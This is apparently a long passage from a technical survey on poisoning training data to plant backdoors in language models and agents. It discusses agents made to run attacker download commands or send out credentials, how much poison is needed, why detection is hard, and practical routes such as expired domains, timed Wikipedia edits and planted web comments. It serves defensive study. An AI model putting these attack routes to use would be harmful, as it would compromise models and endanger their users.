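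An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands on its user's computer. A backdoor in an agent could do much more harm than one that only produces gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text could plant such a backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent by fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and starts a program from the attacker's server.

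The study compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of odd characters that ordinary text doesn't contain. The other was an identity trigger, which was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers.

Hu and colleagues gave the agent each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the malicious command appeared in at least one of the answers. They argue that an attacker needs only one hit, and that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times. They also report how often a single try succeeded. These are the averages over three training runs, measured after all the clean training:

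| Model size | File-path trigger, at least one hit in 32 | File-path trigger, single try | Rare-string trigger, at least one hit in 32 | Rare-string trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every try had an independent 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%. The actual figure for the 4-billion-parameter model was 10.5%, so its successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. The command appeared in about one in six tries on those prompts and never appeared on the rest, nearly 90% of the total. An attacker who kept repeating a prompt from the second group would probably gain little.

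The gap between the triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, may be partly due to the test prompts. The prompts with file paths were requests to set up a machine, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues deliberately left out download and installation tasks. Models trained without poison never produced the malicious command on either set of prompts, so the backdoor is real in both cases. However, the two rates don't measure the effect of the trigger alone.

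Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poison. The documents of one kind demonstrated the attack, as transcripts of conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The others stated a rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software change which mentioned that a certain path now calls for the command. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the stated rule succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the demonstrations on 3.2%.

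Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of replying, which later training on thousands of clean conversations overwrites, while a stated rule is more like a fact about the world. Under this explanation, clean training teaches the agent how to use commands but never contradicts the fact, so the agent can still act on it in a format that the poison never showed. The results are consistent with this, but no experiment tested it directly. The two sets of documents also differed in other ways, such as using 50 writing styles for the rules and only 20 for the demonstrations, and more varied poison may generalize better.

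This result is bad for defenders because a filter could look for the recognizable format of transcripts, which ordinary prose lacks. It also means that the amount of poisoned data an attack needs depends heavily on how the attacker writes that data.

### Do 250 documents suffice?

The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues contradict the claim that 250 documents are enough to poison any language model, which is how people often shorten the result of Souly and colleagues. In five training runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering all three model sizes, the malicious command never appeared. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, but in only 0.07% of individual tries, or roughly 22 of 32,000. A run with 50,000 documents had a slightly lower rate, 0.8% of prompts, which suggests that chance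 accounts for much of the difference between such small numbers.

However, the two studies are hard to compare by number of documents, because their documents differ in length. The 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, so they averaged 200 tokens each, while those in the gibberish experiments averaged 1,680. The 2,500 short documents therefore contain 500,000 tokens in total, only slightly more than the 420,000 in 250 of the long ones.

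| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Clean training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | gibberish | 168,000 | none | failed |
| Souly and colleagues | gibberish | 420,000 | none | worked at every size |
| Zhang and colleagues | gibberish | 1 million | fine-tuning, preference training | survived |
| Hu and colleagues | run a command, rare string | 500,000 | fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | 1.4% of prompts, one run |
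| Hu and colleagues | run a command, rare string | 100 million | the same | 10.5% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | run a command, file path | 100 million | the same | 92.7% of prompts |

The gibberish results agree well. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect at a million tokens but not at 100,000, and the threshold in the larger study lies between 168,000 and 420,000. Attacking the agent took far more poison and had a much weaker effect, unless the attacker could use a trigger and a task that suited the command.

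*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning through the data pipeline more plausible, but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data. The largest model in the gibberish experiments was also much smaller than frontier models.

The three pretraining studies are not independent of one another either, because Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three. Few other groups have tried to repeat these results from scratch because pretraining experiments are so expensive.

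### Whether larger models need less poison

Hu and colleagues make the clearest comparison of model sizes, because their three models were trained on the same amounts of poison and clean text. The success rate rose with size for both triggers, but it also varied a lot between training runs. With the file-path trigger, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, overlapping with the runs at 0.6 billion, which ranged from 0.5% to 30.6%. Only the 4-billion-parameter model was clearly ahead, at 87.9% or more in every run.

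Some of their smaller experiments don't fit the trend. They trained models of all three sizes on 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare string, and increased the clean data with model size, from 15 to 40 to 100 billion tokens. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the rates should have been about equal, and if larger models were also easier to poison, the rates should have risen with model size. Each figure comes from one run, so chance could explain the pattern, but these runs are no evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant for agents.

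Earlier work mostly found that larger models were easier to poison. Souly and colleagues report that Bowen and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024. But according to Zhang and colleagues, that study fine-tuned already trained models using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned a backdoor much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. Zhang and colleagues saw an effect of size only when the planted behaviour was repeating the input, and they note that Rando and Tramèr found no clear relation when they poisoned preference data.

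### Harder behaviours seem to need more examples

Souly and colleagues left open whether a more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from fine-tuning in *SilentCall*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to do its work correctly but, once the system date reached a certain year, to add a command that sent the user's credentials to an attacker, without mentioning it in its reply. In 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

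No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. That 1,000 is more than ten times the 50 to 90 examples that were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. Part of the gap may come from the different model and training settings, and from the stricter definition of success. The trigger was also harder to learn. Every clean example contained a date too, so the agent had to learn which years mattered, whereas a model only has to detect whether a nonsense string is present.

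Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. In one group of four runs that differed only in their random seed, the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, although the training loss was almost the same in all four. A developer watching the loss would see nothing unusual, and a researcher who makes only one run could easily report the wrong threshold.

The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor was installed, as in the earlier studies, though Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold. Their share of the training data affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Among agents with a working backdoor, it fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger in 31 of the 36 trained on no more poisoned examples than clean ones, but in only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. So an attacker can't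 always make up for a weak attack by adding more poison, because the agent starts to misbehave in front of people who never used the trigger.

All these agents learned to produce one fixed command. Hu and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that poisoned pretraining data can plant an equally durable behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into each program the agent edits. An attacker might need far more examples to plant such a behaviour, or might fail.

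### What later training removes

Backdoors survived later training in some experiments but not in others. In the agent experiments, clean post-training barely weakened the backdoor once it had appeared. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. But the harmful-request backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted did not survive, and the imitation of safety training nearly erased the German one. Hu and colleagues misread Souly and colleagues as showing that such backdoors survive fine-tuning and preference training. Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess realistic post-training.

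Later training probably removes a planted behaviour when it teaches the opposite. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it directly opposes a backdoor that complies with them. Ordinary training in using a command line doesn't teach the model that a certain file path means nothing. Another possible explanation for the harmful-request result is that the models never learned the behaviour properly. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models were not capable enough to do so, since the trigger often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. A more capable model might have kept the behaviour, and some "sleeper agent" backdoors that researchers planted by fine-tuning did survive safety training.

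### When the share still matters

The case for counting poisoned examples is strongest when the clean data contains nothing about the trigger. It is weaker for false facts, because the training data usually contains the truth as well. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety site, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the data, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

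This effect is much smaller than that of a gibberish backdoor, but it needs no trigger, so it could reach any patient who asks. The 0.001% figure is hard to apply to other models. It amounts to a million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion and 100 million tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion, and the larger corpus presumably contains more correct medical text to counteract the false claims. Testing whether the share or the absolute amount of false text matters would require varying the amounts of false and correct text separately, as Souly and colleagues did with poisoned and clean documents. When one model covertly passes traits to another through harmless-looking text, the effect does seem to depend on the share of such text.

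The washing-machine company is in a similar position. Its attacker has no rare trigger, and the training data contains 140 honest answers about the same fault alongside his sixty. The GPT-3.5 experiments show that sixty examples can be enough to plant a simple behaviour at a suitable learning rate, and that the other 11,800 examples won't necessarily prevent it. The experiments don't show how much the 140 honest answers will weaken the attack.

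The company could measure this itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training runs, at several poison rates, to see which survive. A company that fine-tunes on 12,000 examples could add 15, 30, 60 or 120 answers recommending an invented repair shop, and train several copies at each level with different seeds. If 60 answers worked in any of the copies, the budget in the threat model would be realistic. If they worked in none, the company would learn only that answers written this way had failed.

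## Why poisoning is harder to detect than evasion

People often call poisoning harder to detect than evasion, partly because a defender doesn't know what to look for when somebody else has planted a backdoor, as a company would if it had planted a harmless one in its own model. An evasion attack causes a failure immediately, while a poisoner may act months before anything goes wrong. Until then, the model passes ordinary tests and the defender has no failing input to study. Even after the model fails, the defender can't easily find the training examples responsible, because they are a tiny part of a huge corpus. Each of these claims is true of some poisoning attacks, but several are false of others, and a few are also true of evasion.

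### The delay between attack and harm

When a misspelled spam message gets past a filter, the recipient can report it, and a report gives the developer the exact input the filter got wrong. Poisoned web text has to go through crawling, filtering, pretraining and post-training before it can affect anyone. By then the attacker may have deleted the page and closed their account, and the developer may have trained several other models on the same crawl.

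However, the delay also helps the defender. She has the poisoned documents before she trains the model, so she can look for them before they do any harm. If she keeps the data, she can search it again whenever someone publishes a better method. Souly and colleagues used a similar argument to justify publishing their results, arguing that the attacker has to choose his poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model, and adapt. In evasion the attacker moves last, because he can try an input on the finished model and change it until it works.

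This advantage shrinks if the developer retrains often, because the attacker can see what worked and improve his next batch. Inspecting the data only helps if the developer can recognize poisoned examples.

### What ordinary tests miss

Tests on ordinary inputs don't reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model does as well on them as a clean model. Fendley and colleagues warn that some researchers call an attack "stealthy" when they mean only that the model passes these tests, or only that the attack uses few poisoned examples. Neither property shows that the poisoned examples would get past a reviewer or a filter.

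The Llama models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did about as well on standard language benchmarks as models fine-tuned without poison. They also mostly behaved normally when tested with strings that resembled the trigger, so a tester who comes close to the trigger will usually see nothing wrong. Testing every possible trigger is impractical too. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ triggers of three tokens, which would take about 32 years to test at a million per second. Auditors have better methods that use the model's internals to search for triggers, but running an ordinary test set doesn't include such a search.

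A model that is vulnerable to evasion also passes ordinary tests, but a tester knows where to look for the vulnerability. She can take any photograph from her test set and search for a small change that changes the model's answer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, as widespread in classifiers that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor's trigger, by contrast, could be a phrase, a date or a file path, and the tester may have no idea which.

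Some poisoning attacks do give the defender failing inputs. An availability attack causes many failures in ordinary use. With an identity trigger, such as questions about worn drum bearings, customers set off the planted behaviour every day, and the failing inputs are in the company's logs, but the company may not have noticed anything wrong with the answers. Evasion can leave the defender in the same position. When a malicious program gets past a virus scanner, the scanner records that failing input as harmless, along with millions of files that really are.

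### A million false alarms

Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. The developer has a very good filter, with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

> Poisoned documents flagged: 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248
>
> Clean documents flagged: 999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000
>
> Poisoned share of all flagged documents: 248 / 1,000,248 ≈ 1 in 4,000

A reviewer who reads one flagged document a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than eight working years to read them all and would find a poisoned one about every eight days. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only one in four million clean documents. The developer also can't tell from the number of flags whether anyone attacked her, because the filter would flag about a million documents in a clean corpus too.

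But she can delete all the flagged documents without reading them, which removes 0.1% of the corpus and leaves two or three poisoned documents. The false alarms make it very hard to investigate an attack, but they needn't stop her from cleaning the data unless they are concentrated in something she needs, such as medical texts or a rare language.

For cleaning, recall matters more. If the developer wants at most 100 poisoned documents to remain, the recall she needs is 1 − 100 / (number planted):

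| Poisoned documents planted | Recall needed to leave at most 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

The figure of 100 comes from the gibberish experiments, in which 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked, so it is not a general safety limit. Fewer than 100 examples were enough to plant a simple behaviour when researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, while planting a command in an agent seems to take far more. An attacker who expects a filter to catch 99% of poisoned documents can also plant 25,000 so that 250 get through.

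A filter's recall is also an average over the poison it was tested on. Documents by one attacker tend to resemble one another, so the filter might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A recall of 99% in testing therefore doesn't mean that the filter will miss 1% of the next attacker's documents.

The base-rate problem arises whenever attacks are rare, so it can affect evasion as well as poisoning. If a deployed assistant gets a million requests a day, 100 of them evasion attempts, an equally good filter would flag 99 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests. About 1 flag in 11 would be correct, and a few people could read them all in a day. If only one request in four million were an attack, the odds would be the same as for the web corpus. Fine-tuning data can be much easier to screen than either requests or web data. With such a filter, the washing-machine company would flag 59 of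 the attacker's 60 answers and only about 12 of the other 11,940. The base-rate argument is therefore strong for pretraining data but weak for small datasets, if a filter this good exists for the attack in question.

### What cryptography can hide

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a model can contain a backdoor that no amount of testing would find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm returns an accurate model, but can alter any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

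One way to build such a backdoor uses digital signatures. A signature is a number computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check it, but only the holder of the key can produce it. The firm alters the model so that it reverses its decision if part of an application is a valid signature for the rest. The bank can submit as many applications as it likes, but without forging a signature it can't feasibly find one for which the altered model's decision differs from the original model's. This guarantee holds only if the bank sees just the model's answers. If it examined the parameters, it might find the part that checks signatures.

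In two other constructions, the bank can examine everything and still not know whether the firm cheated. These constructions apply to simple models whose training begins with randomly drawn numbers. The firm uses the agreed data and algorithm, and cheats only in how it draws those numbers.

| Construction | What the attacker controls | What the tester sees | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
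| Added signature check, for any classifier | The finished model | Answers to inputs she chooses | Forging signatures |
| Random Fourier features, a model with a random first stage | The random numbers | Parameters, training data and random numbers | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions |
| Random network with one hidden layer | The random numbers | Parameters, training data and random numbers | Finding a fully connected group hidden in a large random network |

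None of these attackers poisons data, and someone who poisons data by posting on a forum controls neither the finished model nor the developer's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because existing defences could find the statistical traces that poisoned examples leave in a model's internals. That reason was weak even then, since an attacker who knows about such a defence can try to avoid leaving the traces.

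*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that when a backdoor is planted through false labels or answers, its trigger can't depend on a secret too well hidden for a defender to learn from similar examples. The attacker trains the model on inputs with and without the trigger, each paired with the reaction he wants. If the model then reacts as he wants to new inputs, the training procedure has learned to recognize the trigger. A defender with equally many examples of the same kind can run the same procedure to train her own recognizer.

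In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, one trigger was a sequence of 16 numbers with a large number in one secret position. With 10,000 poisoned sequences, the models distinguished triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders given the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. Another trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and neither the models nor the defenders did better than chance.

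The proof assumes that the defender already has representative, correctly labelled examples of the trigger, which she lacks before anyone has used it. It covers identifying the trigger but not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover an attacker who optimizes the poisoned inputs themselves against a secret key. Within those limits, the defender's only real obstacle is the lack of examples, and an attacker who poisons the data through its labels can't add a cryptographic one.

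### A trigger looks like any other pattern

Another theoretical limit applies to attackers who can only supply data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures became more likely to label a picture "cat" if it contained a hat. The training pictures are plausible and their labels are correct, so it isn't clear why a detector should flag them. Some triggers also arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes another label it "deer".

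*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar triggers in networks that nobody had poisoned. One was a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, a fifth the size of one that researchers had planted in another network. So finding a trigger does not prove that anyone planted it.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or about the attack. They list the assumptions behind the main kinds of defence and what breaks each:

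| What the defence assumes | What breaks the assumption |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal features | An attacker who designs them to blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | A larger but natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones | Some clean-label attacks |
| Every pattern the model needs occurs in more clean examples than the attacker can plant | Useful patterns that are rare |

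Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output for the right label on examples with a certain pattern, when the training set contains k other examples with that pattern. The label here is the one in the training set, so for a dirty-label backdoor it is the attacker's. The strength of the pattern is then

> s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

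or how much one more example helps. An effective trigger has to be strong at some k, because the model must go from ignoring it to obeying it. If a natural pattern is stronger still, Khaddaj and colleagues argue, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defence has no reason to flag the attacker's first.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. In one case the attacker had poisoned 1.5% of the pictures, and the classifier got only 19.9% of pictures with the trigger right. After they removed the 10% of pictures that their method ranked as most suspicious and retrained the classifier, it got 85.1% right, though its accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 percentage points. The method worked about as well in seven other cases. But to measure the strengths they trained 100,000 small classifiers for each case, which would take far too much computation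 with a language model.

The forum attacker illustrates the general problem because his answers don't have to differ from those of honest customers. His intention and the number of accounts he uses make the answers an attack, so the company may learn more from finding out who wrote them than from reading them.

### Tracing a bad output to its examples

Suppose the trigger has finally fired and the company has saved the input and the bad answer. It would like to know which training examples taught the model to give that answer. Estimating this is called data attribution. The direct way is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but that takes a whole training run for each example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

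> influence of d on q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here d is a training example, q is the bad answer, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, with one entry for each parameter. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. Without H, the formula multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results.

In the gradient-matching example, the attacker wanted to change two parameters by +3 and −4, and used one picture that changed them by +2 and −1 and another that changed them by +1 and −3. The first picture scores 3 × 2 + (−4) × (−1) = 10, and the second scores 3 × 1 + (−4) × (−3) = 15. A clean picture that changes the parameters by +4 and +3 scores 3 × 4 + (−4) × 3 = 0, so the defender would look at the two poisoned pictures first.

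A real attack is harder to trace because many poisoned examples have the same effect. If 250 documents plant a backdoor and 249 would have done so equally well, removing any one of them changes nothing, so its true influence is close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues ran into this problem when 5% of the training images were poisoned. They first estimated influence by training on random halves of the dataset. Each half contained more than a thousand poisoned images, so adding another made no difference, and the estimates barely separated poisoned images from clean ones. When they trained on random 30% subsets instead, the separation became almost perfect.

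Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how repetition affects attempts to trace what a language model has learned to specific training documents. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. An attribution method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that imitated the question's wording but were about something else reduced TRAK's recall to almost nothing.

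Part of the trouble was the loss, whose usual gradient contains a factor of 1 − p for a token to which the model gives probability p. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore counts for a hundredth as much as it otherwise would. The same probably happens with a backdoor the model has learned well, because the model has become sure of the planted answer. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its few most relevant tokens instead of averaging over all of them, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. They haven't tried this on poisoned data.

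*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for tracing a model's backdoored behavior to the poisoned examples in its training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on datasets in which about 5% of the examples planted a backdoor, then used prompts that triggered it to search for those examples. Of the 100 examples that influence functions ranked highest, between 3 and 5 were poisoned, no better than picking at random. The best of the other existing methods found up to 10 in its top 100, and the paper's own method, RepT, found 99 or 100. RepT compares the model's internal state at the end of each prompt, and the direction in which the answer pulls that state, instead of gradients over all the parameters.

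That result is impressive, but the setting is easy because the failing prompt contains the same trigger as every poisoned example, which helps a method that compares prompts. A defender with such a prompt might do nearly as well by searching the training data for its unusual phrases. In the experiments with invented facts, BM25, an ordinary word-search method, did well throughout because the facts involved distinctive names. Word search would be much less useful against a trigger that is a topic or a writing style. It could also fail against a 2025 attack by Bouaziz and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues cite. That attack teaches a model to respond to particular prompts that never occur in the training data.

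Attribution has become fast enough for large fine-tuning sets. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, computed compressed gradients for 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. Models trained on insecure code sometimes give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, and the paper also tested whether the method could trace such answers back to the code. Given one insecure and one secure example at random, the method ranked the insecure one higher 60% of the time for one model and 87% for another, where guessing would give 50%. It needs known harmful answers to compare with, so it can't be used to look for a backdoor until someone has seen the harmful output it produces.

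Attribution is much harder for pretraining data. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on pretrained models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, and scored each method by how well its predictions correlated with the results of training on different subsets of the data. Existing methods scored only about 0.07 to 0.15, where 1 would be perfect, and some required too much computation to finish. The STRIDE method scored highest and ran more than twelve times faster than the strongest existing method. But it assumes that the influences of individual examples add up, which poorly describes a backdoor that works only above a certain number of documents.

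*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does not use influence functions because calculating the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, requires too much computation for its model. It instead retrieves the training passages most similar to an output, and describes this as a stand-in for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account".

The result also depends on the attribution method. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, found that none was best at every task and that simple methods which don't estimate influence were sometimes good enough. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Before accusing a contributor of poisoning its model, a company should therefore check that several methods identify the same contributor, and preferably retrain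 the model without that contributor's examples.

### How much of the claim holds

Poisoning is most clearly harder to detect than evasion when an attacker has planted a backdoor with a rare trigger in pretraining data and has not yet used it. The developer has no failing input to investigate, tests look normal, and even an excellent filter flags far more clean examples than poisoned ones. Detection gets easier once the trigger has been used, especially if the poison is in a fine-tuning set that the developer can search. Availability attacks are generally no harder to detect than evasion, because the model fails visibly.

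The difficulty of detecting poisoning doesn't imply that it is harder to defend against than evasion. Researchers can find adversarial examples for almost any classifier, but they can't reliably eliminate them. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a defence that adds random noise to each input before the model sees it. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be, and an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can make larger changes. Their proof also shows that someone could build a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a perfectly robust one, even though every input has a small change that makes it fail. This makes defending against evasion harder still.

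A backdoor may instead be hard to find but easier to remove once somebody knows what it does. Souly and colleagues, for example, largely removed a German-language backdoor with further training.

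## Controlling where training data comes from

Poisoned examples are hard to recognize once they are in a corpus, so a developer gains a lot by limiting who can put them there. For each source, she has to ask who could have changed the data after someone vouched for it and before she trains on it. With web data, that may be someone who buys a domain that a dataset already lists.

### Datasets made of links

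Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each developer then downloads the images, perhaps years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits this delay. A domain name expires if its owner stops paying for it, and anyone can then buy it. The new owner can put any image at addresses that the list still pairs with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different content at the same address.

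At July 2023 domain prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 captioned pictures, for at most $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues tested such an attack on their own copy of the dataset. They chose ten ordinary pictures as targets and a wrong label for each, such as "apple". For each target, they took 1,000 captions that contained the label and replaced their pictures with the target. A model trained on the altered dataset gave six of the ten targets the chosen wrong label, although they had changed only 0.00025% of the dataset for each target.

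They also bought some of the expired domains to see who was still requesting the images, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out this attack, and found none. One case matched the pattern, but it was a domain speculator answering every request with an advertisement.

The control for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a file so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same number. The publisher adds each picture's hash to the list, and the developer's download program discards any picture whose hash has changed. This stops the attack completely if the publisher calculated the hashes before the attacker took over. It also discards a lot of harmless data, because a website that resizes or re-saves a picture changes its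 hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset called Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had their original hash. Checking hashes would therefore have discarded 62% of the pictures that were still online.

Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to a picture, but Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match one. Six of the datasets they studied now come with ordinary hashes, which the most popular download program can check. However, checking is optional, and Carlini and colleagues say many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

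Checking that downloaded pictures match their captions would take less work and might catch the crudest swaps. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how the builders of the LAION datasets used a model called CLIP to score how well each picture fitted its caption, then dropped poor matches. They did this while making the list, so it gives no protection against later swaps. A developer who ran CLIP again on her own download would probably notice an unrelated picture captioned "apple", but not one that an attacker had altered to fool CLIP. The paper also describes how the pipeline for the image model DINOv2 picked 142 million pictures out of 1.2 billion from the web because they resembled pictures in trusted collections. However, an attacker can make pictures that resemble trusted ones too.

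### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and instead publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches the article first, the bad edit stays in that copy permanently. In 2022 the program worked through the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. About a third of reversions took longer than an hour. From these figures they estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of the English articles in a copy. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

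The estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia is based on old edit records, not test edits. Wikipedia blocks accounts and limits how fast they can edit, so nobody is likely to poison that much of it. An attacker targeting only a few articles would have a better chance, because he could try again if an editor undid his change before the snapshot used for training.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a longer period. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours, so if the copying takes 24 hours, a bad edit made at a random time would have about a 90% chance (1 − 2.5/24) of staying out of the copy. Or Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undid half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting would reduce the share of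 bad edits left in the copy from a half to a tenth. Neither control discards any articles, and the second only makes the data a day older.

But those percentages include only edits that somebody eventually undid. A false statement that no editor ever notices will survive any delay.

### Comments under other people's articles

Pages on the open web usually have no trusted first copy to hash and no editor to undo bad changes. The open web also supplies far more text than Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, 97% of documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls, and 0.067% come from Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a stranger could get text into the Common Crawl portion by posting comments under other people's articles, as propagandists do to reach human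 readers.

They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers of their own, then ran the pages through the software that Dolma 3's developers had used to extract and filter text. Their measurements imply the following for a million crawled pages:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
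|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page counts as English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The result is 0.13%, which Graf and colleagues compare with Wikipedia's 0.067%. The comparison is loose, because 0.13% is a share of the pages crawled, while 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Measured the second way, the planted comments would have a larger share. However, 0.13% assumes that the attacker comments on every page that has comments. In a separate count, at most 23% of pages with comments had a form that accepts posts without an account. An attacker who never registers would be limited to about 0.03% of the pages crawled.

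We estimate that he would have to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the dataset, since a comment on a suitable page has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, chance of reaching it. But the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues totaled 420,000 tokens, while these comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens. Matching that total would take about 8,400 surviving comments, or about 210,000 posted ones. The existing experiments don't settle whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more.

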